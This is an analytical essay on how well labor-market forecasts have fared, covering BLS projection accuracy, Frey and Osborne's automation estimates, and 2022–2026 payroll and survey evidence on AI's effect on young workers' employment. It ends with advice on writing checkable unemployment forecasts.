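In most of these cases, forecasters saw a real change but extrapolated it too far. Machines replaced farm workers, employers wanted more graduates, and AI learned to read scans. The forecasts went wrong on total spending, on how much more people would buy at a lower price, or on what employers would do when they couldn't find the workers they wanted. Current forecasts of mass unemployment and of worker shortage need the most scrutiny on these points.

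That pattern is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because people choose old forecasts that support their argument. The *Life* cover is famous because it was wrong. Anyone who predicted in 1947 that farms would soon need far fewer people was right, and so were the British hand-weavers who feared the mechanized loom, but writers who want to show that automation scares are foolish have no reason to cite them. A writer on the other side could cite coal towns and typing pools to make forecasters look too optimistic.

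Amodei expects AI to do most of what people do, which none of the technologies in these cases did. The 1964 tax cut worked because the least-educated people, who were the last to be hired, could still do work that employers would pay for. If AI could do that work for less, more spending would create work for AI rather than for them.

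## How official job projections have scored

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead, then checks the projections against the results. This record is a fairer test of forecasting than famous mistakes such as Hinton's remark about radiologists, because nobody chose the projections for having failed. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections, however, because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data.

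### How BLS makes a projection

BLS starts with Census Bureau population projections, estimates what share of each demographic group will be in the labor force, and adds up the groups. It feeds that labor force into a model of the whole economy to get total output and employment. It then estimates how much each of about 300 industries will produce and how many workers each will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations. In 2019, for example, 25.8 percent of airline workers were flight attendants and 16.1 percent were pilots or flight engineers.

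*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020) illustrates the last step with an economy that has two industries, manufacturing and services, each employing half of all workers. Half of manufacturing workers have production jobs and no service workers do, so production jobs are 25 percent of the total. If manufacturing shrinks to 20 percent of employment, production jobs fall to 10 percent.

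BLS can also change the projected mix of occupations within an industry. If AI lets an insurance company handle the same number of claims with fewer clerks, the effect should appear in that mix.

### Scores against a naive forecast

No independent projections cover the same occupations, so BLS compares its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. It adds up each forecast's errors in those shares and judges the one with the lower total more accurate.

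Suppose clerks hold 30 percent of jobs, nurses 20 percent and everyone else 50 percent. Ten years later the shares are 24, 25 and 51 percent. The naive forecast, that shares would stay the same, missed by 6, 5 and 1 points, a total of 12. A forecast of 28, 22 and 50 percent would have missed by 4, 3 and 1, a total of 8. Half of the naive total, 6 percent, is also the share of jobs that moved from one occupation to another.

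The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 is the newest evaluation. The table also includes the bureau's evaluations for 2006–16, 2008–18 and 2012–22.

| Decade | Job growth, projected | Job growth, actual | Direction right | BLS error | Naive error | Occupations where BLS was closer | Occupations where the naive forecast was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
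| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% | 14.5 | 15.8 | 461 | 298 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 | 316 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 | 345 |

BLS projections beat the naive forecast, which assumed that nothing would change, every time, but only by 4 to 8 percent. In the latest round, BLS was closer in 475 occupations and the naive forecast was closer in 345, or about two in five.

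The 86 percent score for direction is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. The BLS figure seems to cover a different set of groups, but the comparison suggests that the score is high largely because most kinds of work grow in most decades.

Nearly all of BLS's advantage over the naive forecast in 2014–24 came from three major groups: office support, production, and healthcare practitioners such as doctors and nurses. In office support, the group that matters most for AI, the share of jobs changed by 2.07 points and BLS's projection was off by 1.44, so BLS apparently foresaw only about 30 percent of the change. In healthcare support, which includes care aides, BLS expected the share to shift by nearly half a point, but it hardly moved. The naive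 forecast has been more accurate than BLS in that group three times in a row, though changes in how the government classifies occupations may explain some of this.

The naive error rose from 15.8 in 2006–16 to 21.1 in 2014–24, which means the share of jobs that moved between occupations rose from about 8 percent to roughly 10 percent. The job market might be changing faster, but the rise might also reflect the pandemic, which fell in the later decade, or a change in BLS's method. In the 2012–22 round, BLS left out occupations whose official definitions had changed, but in the 2014–24 round it converted them so that it could include them all.

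Because BLS scores shares of employment, its errors in total employment don't affect the comparison with the naive forecast. Total employment grew 6.8 percentage points less than projected in 2006–16 and 6.4 points more in 2014–24. BLS attributes the shortfall to the recession of 2007–2009, and the later excess to the recoveries from that recession and from the pandemic. The 6.4 points amount to nearly 10 million jobs, about as many as the extra job-seekers implied by the low end of Amodei's forecast. Recessions and recoveries can therefore shift employment from a ten-year projection by about as much as the low end of the displacement he predicts.

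### Would extrapolation do as well?

The economist Maxim Massenkoff tested a much longer record, the *Occupational Outlook* series, in which BLS has described the prospects of individual occupations for about 80 years. The descriptions are often in words instead of numbers, so he used a language model to turn them into data. *Predicting Job Loss?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarizes his 2025 paper. Occupations that BLS expected to grow quickly did grow significantly faster than those it expected to stagnate or shrink. But its predictions were not much better than assuming that each occupation would grow as it had over the previous decade.

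Some of the reasoning in the series was good. In 1974 BLS noted that large shopping centers would reduce the number of deliveries truck drivers had to make. But in 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of airline workers, and few such aircraft ever flew.

Massenkoff concludes that jobs have generally disappeared over decades, not years, so one decade has been a useful guide to the next. His finding supports the view that neither mass unemployment nor a general worker shortage is coming soon, but it can't rule out a break with past trends, which would make forecasts that extrapolate them less accurate. Amodei and Narayanan disagree about whether AI will cause such a break.

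Atalay compared BLS projections with actual changes in 100 broad occupational categories between 2010 and 2019. The projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation in how fast each category's share of jobs grew or shrank, up from 16.3 percent for 2000 to 2010. These results are respectable for a ten-year forecast, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

Telemarketing is his example of a badly wrong projection. In 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would rise by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

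BLS more often gets the direction of change right and the size wrong. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) found that BLS had underestimated total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. His most extreme example is data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553 percent against a projected 23 percent, although some of that growth may be employers retitling existing work. BLS also expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but it fell after 2014. Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges instead of single figures and justify any projection that departs from an established trend.

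This pattern suggests that when people cite a BLS projection to calm fears about a particular occupation, the real change will probably be larger. But two or three times a small projected change is still fairly small and far below what Amodei expects, so the pattern doesn't support his forecast either.

### Full employment by assumption

The most important limit on BLS projections is that BLS assumes full employment in the target year, meaning the lowest unemployment rate that doesn't push up inflation. It licenses a model of the economy from S&P Global, which designed the model to reach full employment regardless of what happens in the years before.

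Suppose a country has 1,000 people in its labor force and BLS treats 4 percent unemployment as full employment. Its projection for the target year will therefore have 960 people employed. If AI eliminates 100 of the country's 200 office jobs, the projection will show office employment falling by half and employment elsewhere rising from 760 to 860. It will show 4 percent unemployment even if none of the 100 office workers finds another job and the actual rate is 14 percent.

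The projections would also leave out displacement that drove people out of the labor force, because BLS projects participation by extending past trends. The tables show which jobs BLS expects people to have, on the assumption that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

The assumption is sensible because nobody can predict recessions ten years ahead, and students choosing a career need to know about lasting changes, not temporary ones. But it can make growth rates misleading when BLS starts from a slump. In its 2010 projections, BLS expected employment in both construction and computing to grow by about 22 percent in ten years. Construction had lost nearly a quarter of its jobs since 2006, so even after that growth it would have been 7 percent smaller than before the crash. Computing was already bigger than in 2006, so its projected growth was a real expansion.

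According to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also grades its projections of GDP and the unemployment rate against the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what they would have been with the economy at full capacity. If AI caused mass unemployment in 2035, a projection of about 4 percent unemployment could still score well on that test, as long as the estimate of full-capacity unemployment hadn't also risen.

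The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls its results projections rather than forecasts. It describes a projection as a plausible scenario that helps people understand long-term trends. Its assumptions include no major wars or pandemics, no important changes in law, and no extremely rapid structural change.

### The ten-million-worker gap

Someone who ignores these assumptions can easily find a worker shortage in the tables. In the early 2000s the consultant Roger Herman, co-author of the 2003 book *Impending Crisis*, took the BLS projection of 167,754,000 jobs in 2010, subtracted the projected labor force of 157,721,000 people, and announced that the country would be "10,033,000 people short".

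The subtraction doesn't work, because one figure counts jobs and the other counts people. If 100 people have jobs and ten of them have a second one, there are 110 jobs and no shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that supply and demand will balance, so its tables can't show a shortage or mass unemployment. The BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* from 2008 called the comparison "incorrect". Herman later conceded that he was comparing apples and oranges but still expected a shortage of millions of skilled workers.

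In *Will There Really be a Labor Shortage?* (2003), Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor who doubted the skills gap, concluded that the predicted shortage was a myth. Knowledge at Wharton reported that he accepted employers might well find recruiting harder. He later compared the alarm to the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000.

In 2010 the unemployment rate was 9.5 percent, partly because of a financial crisis that Herman could hardly have predicted. But his gap would have been meaningless even without the crisis, as later versions of the same calculation show. For 2014 the gap was only 2.4 million. For 2018, according to The Fiscal Times' *Recession Aside, Are We Headed for a Labor Shortage?* (2010), BLS projected 166.2 million jobs and a labor force of 166.9 million, so the projected shortage of workers had become a shortage of 700,000 jobs. One likely reason is that in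 2008 BLS stopped counting second jobs in its projections. The economy had 161.0 million jobs in 2018, 5.2 million fewer than projected, an error more than seven times the size of the projected gap.

Forecasters continued to predict worker shortages. Lewis (2010) reported a prediction by Barry Bluestone, an economist at Northeastern University, that by 2018 there could be five million more jobs than workers to fill them. She also quoted Cappelli as saying, "They've been predicting a labor shortage since the mid-1990's". Unemployment was low by 2018, but the economy had far fewer jobs than BLS had projected. Lightcast's estimate of a deficit of 6 million workers by 2032 avoids Herman's mistake of comparing a number of jobs with a number of people.

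### The 47 percent of jobs at risk

On the other side of the debate, the best-known number is Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation. They labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with advice from machine learning experts, then trained a statistical model on those labels and data about the skills each occupation requires. They applied the model to 702 occupations and counted those with a probability of automation above 70 percent as high-risk. Jobs that required persuasion, originality or caring for others had the lowest estimated risk.

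An occupation that loses half its jobs over 20 years shrinks by about 29 percent per decade. Declines that fast are unusual. From 1999 to 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and they held just 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. The occupations that writers on automation most often cite as vulnerable generally did not disappear either. Total employment in 27 of them, including truck drivers, cashiers and lawyers, rose 7.5 percent, from 31.2 million in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, slightly faster than employment as a whole.

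Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs would remain, so this doesn't refute them. The fairer test is whether the occupations they ranked as riskiest did worse than the others.

Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation in occupational employment growth between 2010 and 2019, which was useful but less than the BLS projections explained. Together, the two explained about a third of the variation. Coelli and Borland found that the probabilities had much less predictive value. Part of the difference may be due to Atalay's broad occupational categories, since he reports weaker relationships when he uses more detailed ones.

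Even in Atalay's results, a high probability of automation had a modest effect. He gives a formula for combining the two sources:

growth in an occupation's share of jobs over ten years = 10/9 × (0.087 + 0.880 × BLS projection − 0.160 × probability of automation)

If BLS projects the same growth for two occupations, and Frey and Osborne give one a 99 percent probability of automation and the other 1 percent, the formula puts the first only about 17 points behind the second after a decade. If the second occupation's share held steady, the first's would fall from, say, 2.0 percent to about 1.7 percent.

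In a newer check, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, the period in which generative AI arrived. Their study, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, is a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay | Occupations that lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% | 21 |
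| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected, but a small occupation can sway the averages because they give every occupation the same weight. Employment of fashion and other models, whose work Frey and Osborne rated 98 percent likely to be automated, rose by 131 percent. Without the models, the average for the high-risk group would be about −6 percent, the same as for the moderate-risk group. The 70 occupations also aren't a representative sample, because they come from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most and least applicable.

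Past growth was a poor guide to later employment for interpreters and translators. Their numbers rose by 49 percent from 2008 to 2018, more than twice as fast as BLS had projected, but fell by 9 percent from 2019 to 2024. Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, and the pandemic disrupted many jobs in the same years.

### How BLS allows for AI

BLS treats AI like any other technology. It starts from the historical trend and adjusts it only where it finds convincing evidence that the trend will change. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, give two earlier examples. In the early 2000s digital cameras were clearly replacing film, so BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, although past data showed no decline. In the 2010s it made no adjustment for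 driverless trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

Machovec and colleagues present both decisions as successes, and the one about trucks clearly was. But the number of photographic process workers fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS predicted the decline but underestimated it by a factor of nearly three, at the upper end of Heppner's range.

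For 2023 to 2033, BLS assumed that AI would reduce employment of insurance claims adjusters by 4.4 percent. It projected that employment of software developers would grow 17.9 percent because it expected demand for software to outpace productivity. Machovec and colleagues used information from June 2024, before companies had coding agents like those they use now.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also began to sort occupations by their exposure to AI. It combined five outside studies, three of what AI could do and two of how people use Claude and Copilot. TechInformed reported that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the highest of the four categories. BLS warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a category is not a forecast of job losses. The three studies of what AI could do are based on AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier.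 BLS ranks occupations against each other, so the categories would not change if AI became twice as capable at every job.

In its newest projections, published on August 27, 2026, BLS expects employment to grow 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) links the slowdown partly to the drop in immigration. The year before, BLS had projected growth of 3.1 percent for 2024 to 2034, so its outlook for total employment did not worsen during a year of rapid AI progress. AI progress could not have worsened it directly, because the projections assume full employment.

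AI appears in the projections for particular industries and occupations, as a source of both gains and losses:

| Industry or occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 | Main reason BLS gives |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6% | Demand for AI and data tools |
| Computing infrastructure and data processing | +25.1% | Adoption of AI |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +8.6% | Demand for AI systems, research and consulting |
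| Sales occupations | −1.4% | E-commerce and AI sales tools |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | Automation, including AI |

If BLS has underestimated the decline in office and administrative support by Heppner's factor of two to three, those occupations would lose 1.5 million to 2.3 million jobs instead of the projected 752,100. Even the larger loss would be only about 1 percent of all employment. BLS projects the fastest growth, 13.3 percent, in healthcare support, where the naive forecast has been more accurate than BLS's in each of the last three rounds.

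BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of projected changes rather than the exact figures, which can be far off. If total employment growth fell 6.8 points short of the projection, as it did in 2006–16, the projected gain of 5.9 million jobs would become a loss of about 5.6 million, even without any effect from AI.

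## What labor data since 2022 show

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of employment records to search for effects of AI. US totals show nothing resembling mass displacement. The strongest evidence of any displacement is among people in their early twenties.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. ADP runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by the extent to which language models could do or speed up their tasks.

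Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

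The 19 percent is a difference between two groups of young people, not a share of jobs destroyed. It also involves few people by national standards. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. So at most 57 of every 1,000 workers were young people in exposed jobs, and about 12 of those are missing. If the whole country resembled the sample, that would be at most 2 million people, some of whom have probably found work in less exposed occupations.

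The gap comes from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and in exposed occupations the rate of leaving fell at least as much as elsewhere. What fell further in exposed occupations was the rate at which firms took young people on. Axios expected companies to begin this way. (Hyman and colleagues did find suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.)

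Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, which separate requests that automate a task from requests that help a person do it. In occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Use that helps people was not linked to slower growth among the young and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The three economists suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. However, reliance on textbook knowledge overlaps heavily with education, and after they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, its link to slower hiring was no longer significant.

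### Causes other than AI

Critics of the first version, in August 2025, offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed remote work or technology companies' hiring spree during the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo thinks young people are suffering because firms are neither hiring nor firing much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in firms they could follow back to 2018.

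| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, and excluding technology firms or computer occupations doesn't change it much either. Accounting for education halves it. The figure in the last row is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

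It isn't obvious whether to adjust for education. If AI replaces the skills colleges teach, it should hurt graduates in particular, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. If recent graduates did worse for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in 2020, the adjustment is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

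Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain and had occurred by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The most serious weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 the most exposed fifth fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update by the same three economists, adds that the discrepancy is concentrated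 in education, health care and public administration.

Government payroll records provide better support. Tucker (2026), of the Census Bureau, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12.4 percent in the most exposed industries relative to others by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. Meng and Chen (2026), who report this result in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, also point to their own earlier finding that similar relative declines occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Employers evidently hire fewer young people for these jobs in downturns. Hiring has slowed since 2022, but there has been no such recession, so a decline of this size still needs another cause.

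### Studies that found little or nothing

Denmark offers a more direct test, because the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard know which workplaces encouraged their staff to use AI. Young Danish workers have also lost ground. If AI were the cause, one would expect the decline to cluster in the workplaces that encouraged its use, but according to Meng and Chen, it did not. Baird and colleagues (2026) found a positive association between entry-level hiring and firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. This is weaker evidence than the Danish result, because growing firms may be quicker to buy new tools.

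Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies in the United States and Britain that found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI from 2022 onward. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Head Topics described a Statistics Canada study that found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers were hiring fewer young people even for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

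The Budget Lab at Yale measured how much each occupation's share of the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have shrunk the occupations most exposed to AI, but the Budget Lab team described the labor market as mostly stable in an article for Brookings.

This is consistent with the payroll study, because the tracker was built to detect large shifts between occupations, and the gap in the ADP records is mostly between age groups. If an accounting firm keeps its 45-year-old accountants and hires no graduates for two years, accountants' share of all workers hardly changes.

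Anthropic's Peter McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, relative to everyone else (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He expects that AI will not noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027. He thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for it to replace whole jobs, since there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task.

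His comparison misses some unemployment in the group where the payroll study found an effect. Statisticians classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never worked have no occupation and are left out of the comparison.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result is one that doesn't differ clearly from zero. It may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too noisy to reveal one. Meng and Chen tried to estimate how large an effect the null results leave open. Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which employers cut an hour of employment for every hour that AI saves.

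1. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour of work with AI therefore saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.
2. Under full conversion, an occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI would lose 3.6 percent of its jobs.
3. Meng and Chen assume that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Their figures then imply that workers in the exposed occupations do about 13 percentage points more of their work with AI than workers in the comparison group.
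4. Full conversion would thus have cut employment in the exposed occupations by 0.36 × 13, or a little under 5 percent, relative to the others.
5. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison from the government's household survey. Employment in the exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than in the others from early 2022 to early 2026. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 5.0 percent less growth to 7.6 percent more.

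If employers had turned every hour saved by AI into job cuts, the response would have been 0.36 in the units Meng and Chen use. The data exclude any response above 0.39, so the survey would still have shown no clear effect.

If the exposed occupations held a third of US jobs, a 5 percent loss would be about 2.7 million jobs. The survey would probably have shown losses much larger than that, so it is good evidence that nothing like the 10 million extra unemployed in Amodei's forecast has happened yet. It provides little evidence about smaller estimates. Goldman Sachs's figure of 10,000 to 15,000 fewer jobs a month would come to about half a million over three years, a fifth of the loss the comparison could miss.

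The bound depends on a doubtful assumption about who uses AI. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, reported AI hours rose with exposure only about 23 percent as steeply as Meng and Chen assume. If the same were true across individual occupations, full conversion would have cut employment in the exposed group by only about 1 percent, which is too small for the household survey to detect. The estimate for the 22 groups is imprecise, and Meng and Chen don't consider it conclusive.

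Another government survey, which asks employers, gives a similar result. Across 686 occupations, employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 was 0.7 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure, with a margin of error running from 2.2 percent lower to 0.8 percent higher. That margin would have to shrink by more than half to exclude full conversion. Without an adjustment for broad occupational group, growth was 2.7 percent lower, which is clearly different from zero. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, gives 1.6 percent lower. Some exposed occupations were already falling behind, so a researcher who looked only at data since 2022 could easily attribute the whole difference to AI.

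Meng and Chen treat unemployment comparisons as weaker evidence because people who lose their jobs may not stay unemployed for long. In their model, 45 percent of unemployed people find a job or stop looking each month, so even large job losses might raise the unemployment rate only slightly. They estimate that the rate for highly exposed workers rose by 0.21 percentage points relative to other workers between November 2022 and January 2026, and they rule out a rise of more than about 0.6 points. The same gap had widened by 0.31 points between 2015 and 2019.

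The Danish evidence is the most informative. Meng and Chen calculate that job losses among young Danes can account for at most 34 to 43 percent of the time AI saved, assuming that workers who took up AI because their employer encouraged it save as much time as other users. If that assumption holds, most of the saved time went into something else, perhaps extra output or an easier day.

Meng and Chen chose several details of their method after seeing the results. An earlier run of their simulation, with 499 random draws, appeared to exclude full conversion of the savings into job cuts in one variant, but a run with nearly 2 million draws did not. The difference between a bound of 0.39 and one of 0.35 therefore deserves little weight. It matters more that people have been using AI for about a twentieth of their working hours, so even full conversion would be hard to detect.

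### Vacancies by sector

A worker shortage should be easier to detect than displacement because employers advertise vacancies. US vacancies peaked in March 2022 and then fell for more than three years, which Fortune (2025) attributed partly to high interest rates. They have recovered somewhat since December 2025.

Recent changes in job openings differ a lot between sectors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*.

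| Vacancy rate | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Construction | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Manufacturing | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Professional and business services | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Information | 4.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Accommodation and food services | 6.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
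| All sectors | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Health care has the highest vacancy rate, as demographers would expect, and nearly a fifth of all vacancies. But its rate has barely changed in a year and isn't much higher than in professional services, where AI is said to be replacing people. Construction and manufacturing fit Bezos's forecast better. Vacancies in construction rose by 45 percent over the year, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

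Employers in exposed office industries are also seeking more workers. Irwin reported that vacancies rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Added to September's preliminary count, the increase would bring the vacancy rate in finance and insurance to about 6.4 percent, above health care's September rate. Both Gudell's mismatch forecast and Amodei's displacement forecast imply the opposite.

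One month of data proves little. Employers hired at the same rate in October as in September (3.4 percent), so the extra vacancies had not yet led to more hiring. AI may also be distorting the count, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. The Bureau's revisions are large too. In December 2025 it estimated 7.66 million vacancies for September of that year, but it now estimates 7.17 million. That revision of about half a million is larger than the increase of 354,000 over the following year.

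### The wage test

Pay in the United States rose more slowly than prices in the year to November 2026, so the country as a whole does not meet the wage test for a labor shortage. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the same year, which should have raised real pay if demand for labor had held steady. Demand has probably weakened too, though prices can rise faster than pay for a while even in a tight labor market, because employers adjust wages slowly.

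A national average can hide a shortage in one kind of work, so the test should also compare pay between jobs. The ADP records allow a rough comparison. The less exposed occupations include construction and other hands-on work, where Lightcast and Gudell expect shortages. If those shortages had already begun, base pay should be rising faster there than in exposed office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, which is what a shortage of hands-on workers would produce, but starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Base pay excludes overtime and bonuses, which might rise first for builders or nurses in short supply.

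The same figures are evidence against severe displacement. Employers who no longer needed young analysts could offer new ones less, but young recruits' starting pay has no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Employers may instead dislike cutting advertised salaries and hire fewer people. AI may also push pay in both directions, by taking over the expert part of some jobs and the routine part of others, with the effects roughly canceling out.

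### Which outcomes fit so far

Nationally, the data best fit a labor market with neither mass unemployment nor a worker shortage. Layoffs are near historic lows at 1 percent of employment a month, and unemployment was 4.0 percent in November. Employment among adults in their prime working years, which would fall if displaced people stopped looking for work, was near its highest in decades in mid-2026, according to McCrory.

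There is little evidence of a general mismatch, because vacancies and unemployment have not risen together. From 2022 to 2025 vacancies fell while unemployment rose a little, and in 2026 vacancies have risen while unemployment has held steady or dipped. The 2026 changes in vacancies and unemployment are consistent with a shortage, but the changes in pay are not. Either displacement or an ordinary slowdown could explain the 2022 to 2025 figures for the whole economy, and the record vacancies of 2022 were bound to fall anyway. AI has more likely than not displaced some young workers in exposed jobs. The widening gap, the age pattern and the link to using AI to automate work support this, while the Danish result and the effect of adjusting for education are the best reasons to doubt it.

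Three other changes coincided with the spread of AI and make the totals hard to interpret. First, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so higher rates should have mainly hurt workers less exposed to AI. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and banks. The gap between more and less exposed workers also kept growing after rates had peaked, though CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still lists interest rates among the reasons employers are hiring less.

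Overhiring after 2021 explains the gap for young workers only partly, at best. If it were the main cause, the gap should be concentrated in technology companies, but it is nearly as large without them. Other office employers may have overhired too, though, and an overstaffed firm will stop recruiting graduates long before it dismisses anyone. Such a firm is hard to distinguish in the ADP data from one that has given its graduates' work to AI.

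Lower immigration is the change most likely to hide displacement in the unemployment rate. If the million people who left the labor force over the past year had all stayed in the country and looked for work without finding any, there would have been 7.9 million unemployed people in November instead of the 6.9 million listed in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), and the rate would have been 4.6 percent. That is an upper limit, since many of the million retired and most immigrants who look for work find it, but it is still well below 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range.

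## How to write a labor forecast that can be checked

Amodei gave a number and a deadline for his forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, which is more than most people in this debate have done. But he didn't say whether one month at 10 percent would be enough, so people could still argue in 2030 about whether the forecast came true. He also didn't say how likely he thought it was. Bezos gave neither a number nor a date for the labor shortage he predicted. Both could have made their forecasts checkable with a few extra sentences.

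### Eight steps

1. Name the statistic, its publisher and the version that counts. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 6,000 fewer jobs in its survey of employers and 22,000 more employed people in its household survey, so a forecast that "employment" would rise was both right and wrong. In the same release it cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. The author of Manifold's *Unemployment rate for new college grads increases in 2026?*, a question on a site where people bet on outcomes, handled this well. The wording names one data series, ignores missing months and uses the values published on the day the first figure for 2027 appears. Missing months are a real problem, because a government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025.

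2. Fix the date and the population. "Within five years" could mean a single bad month or a five-year average. A three-month average is a good compromise because it smooths out sampling error. The population matters as much. In November the unemployment rate was 13.5 percent for teenagers and 2.4 percent for people over 25 with a bachelor's degree.

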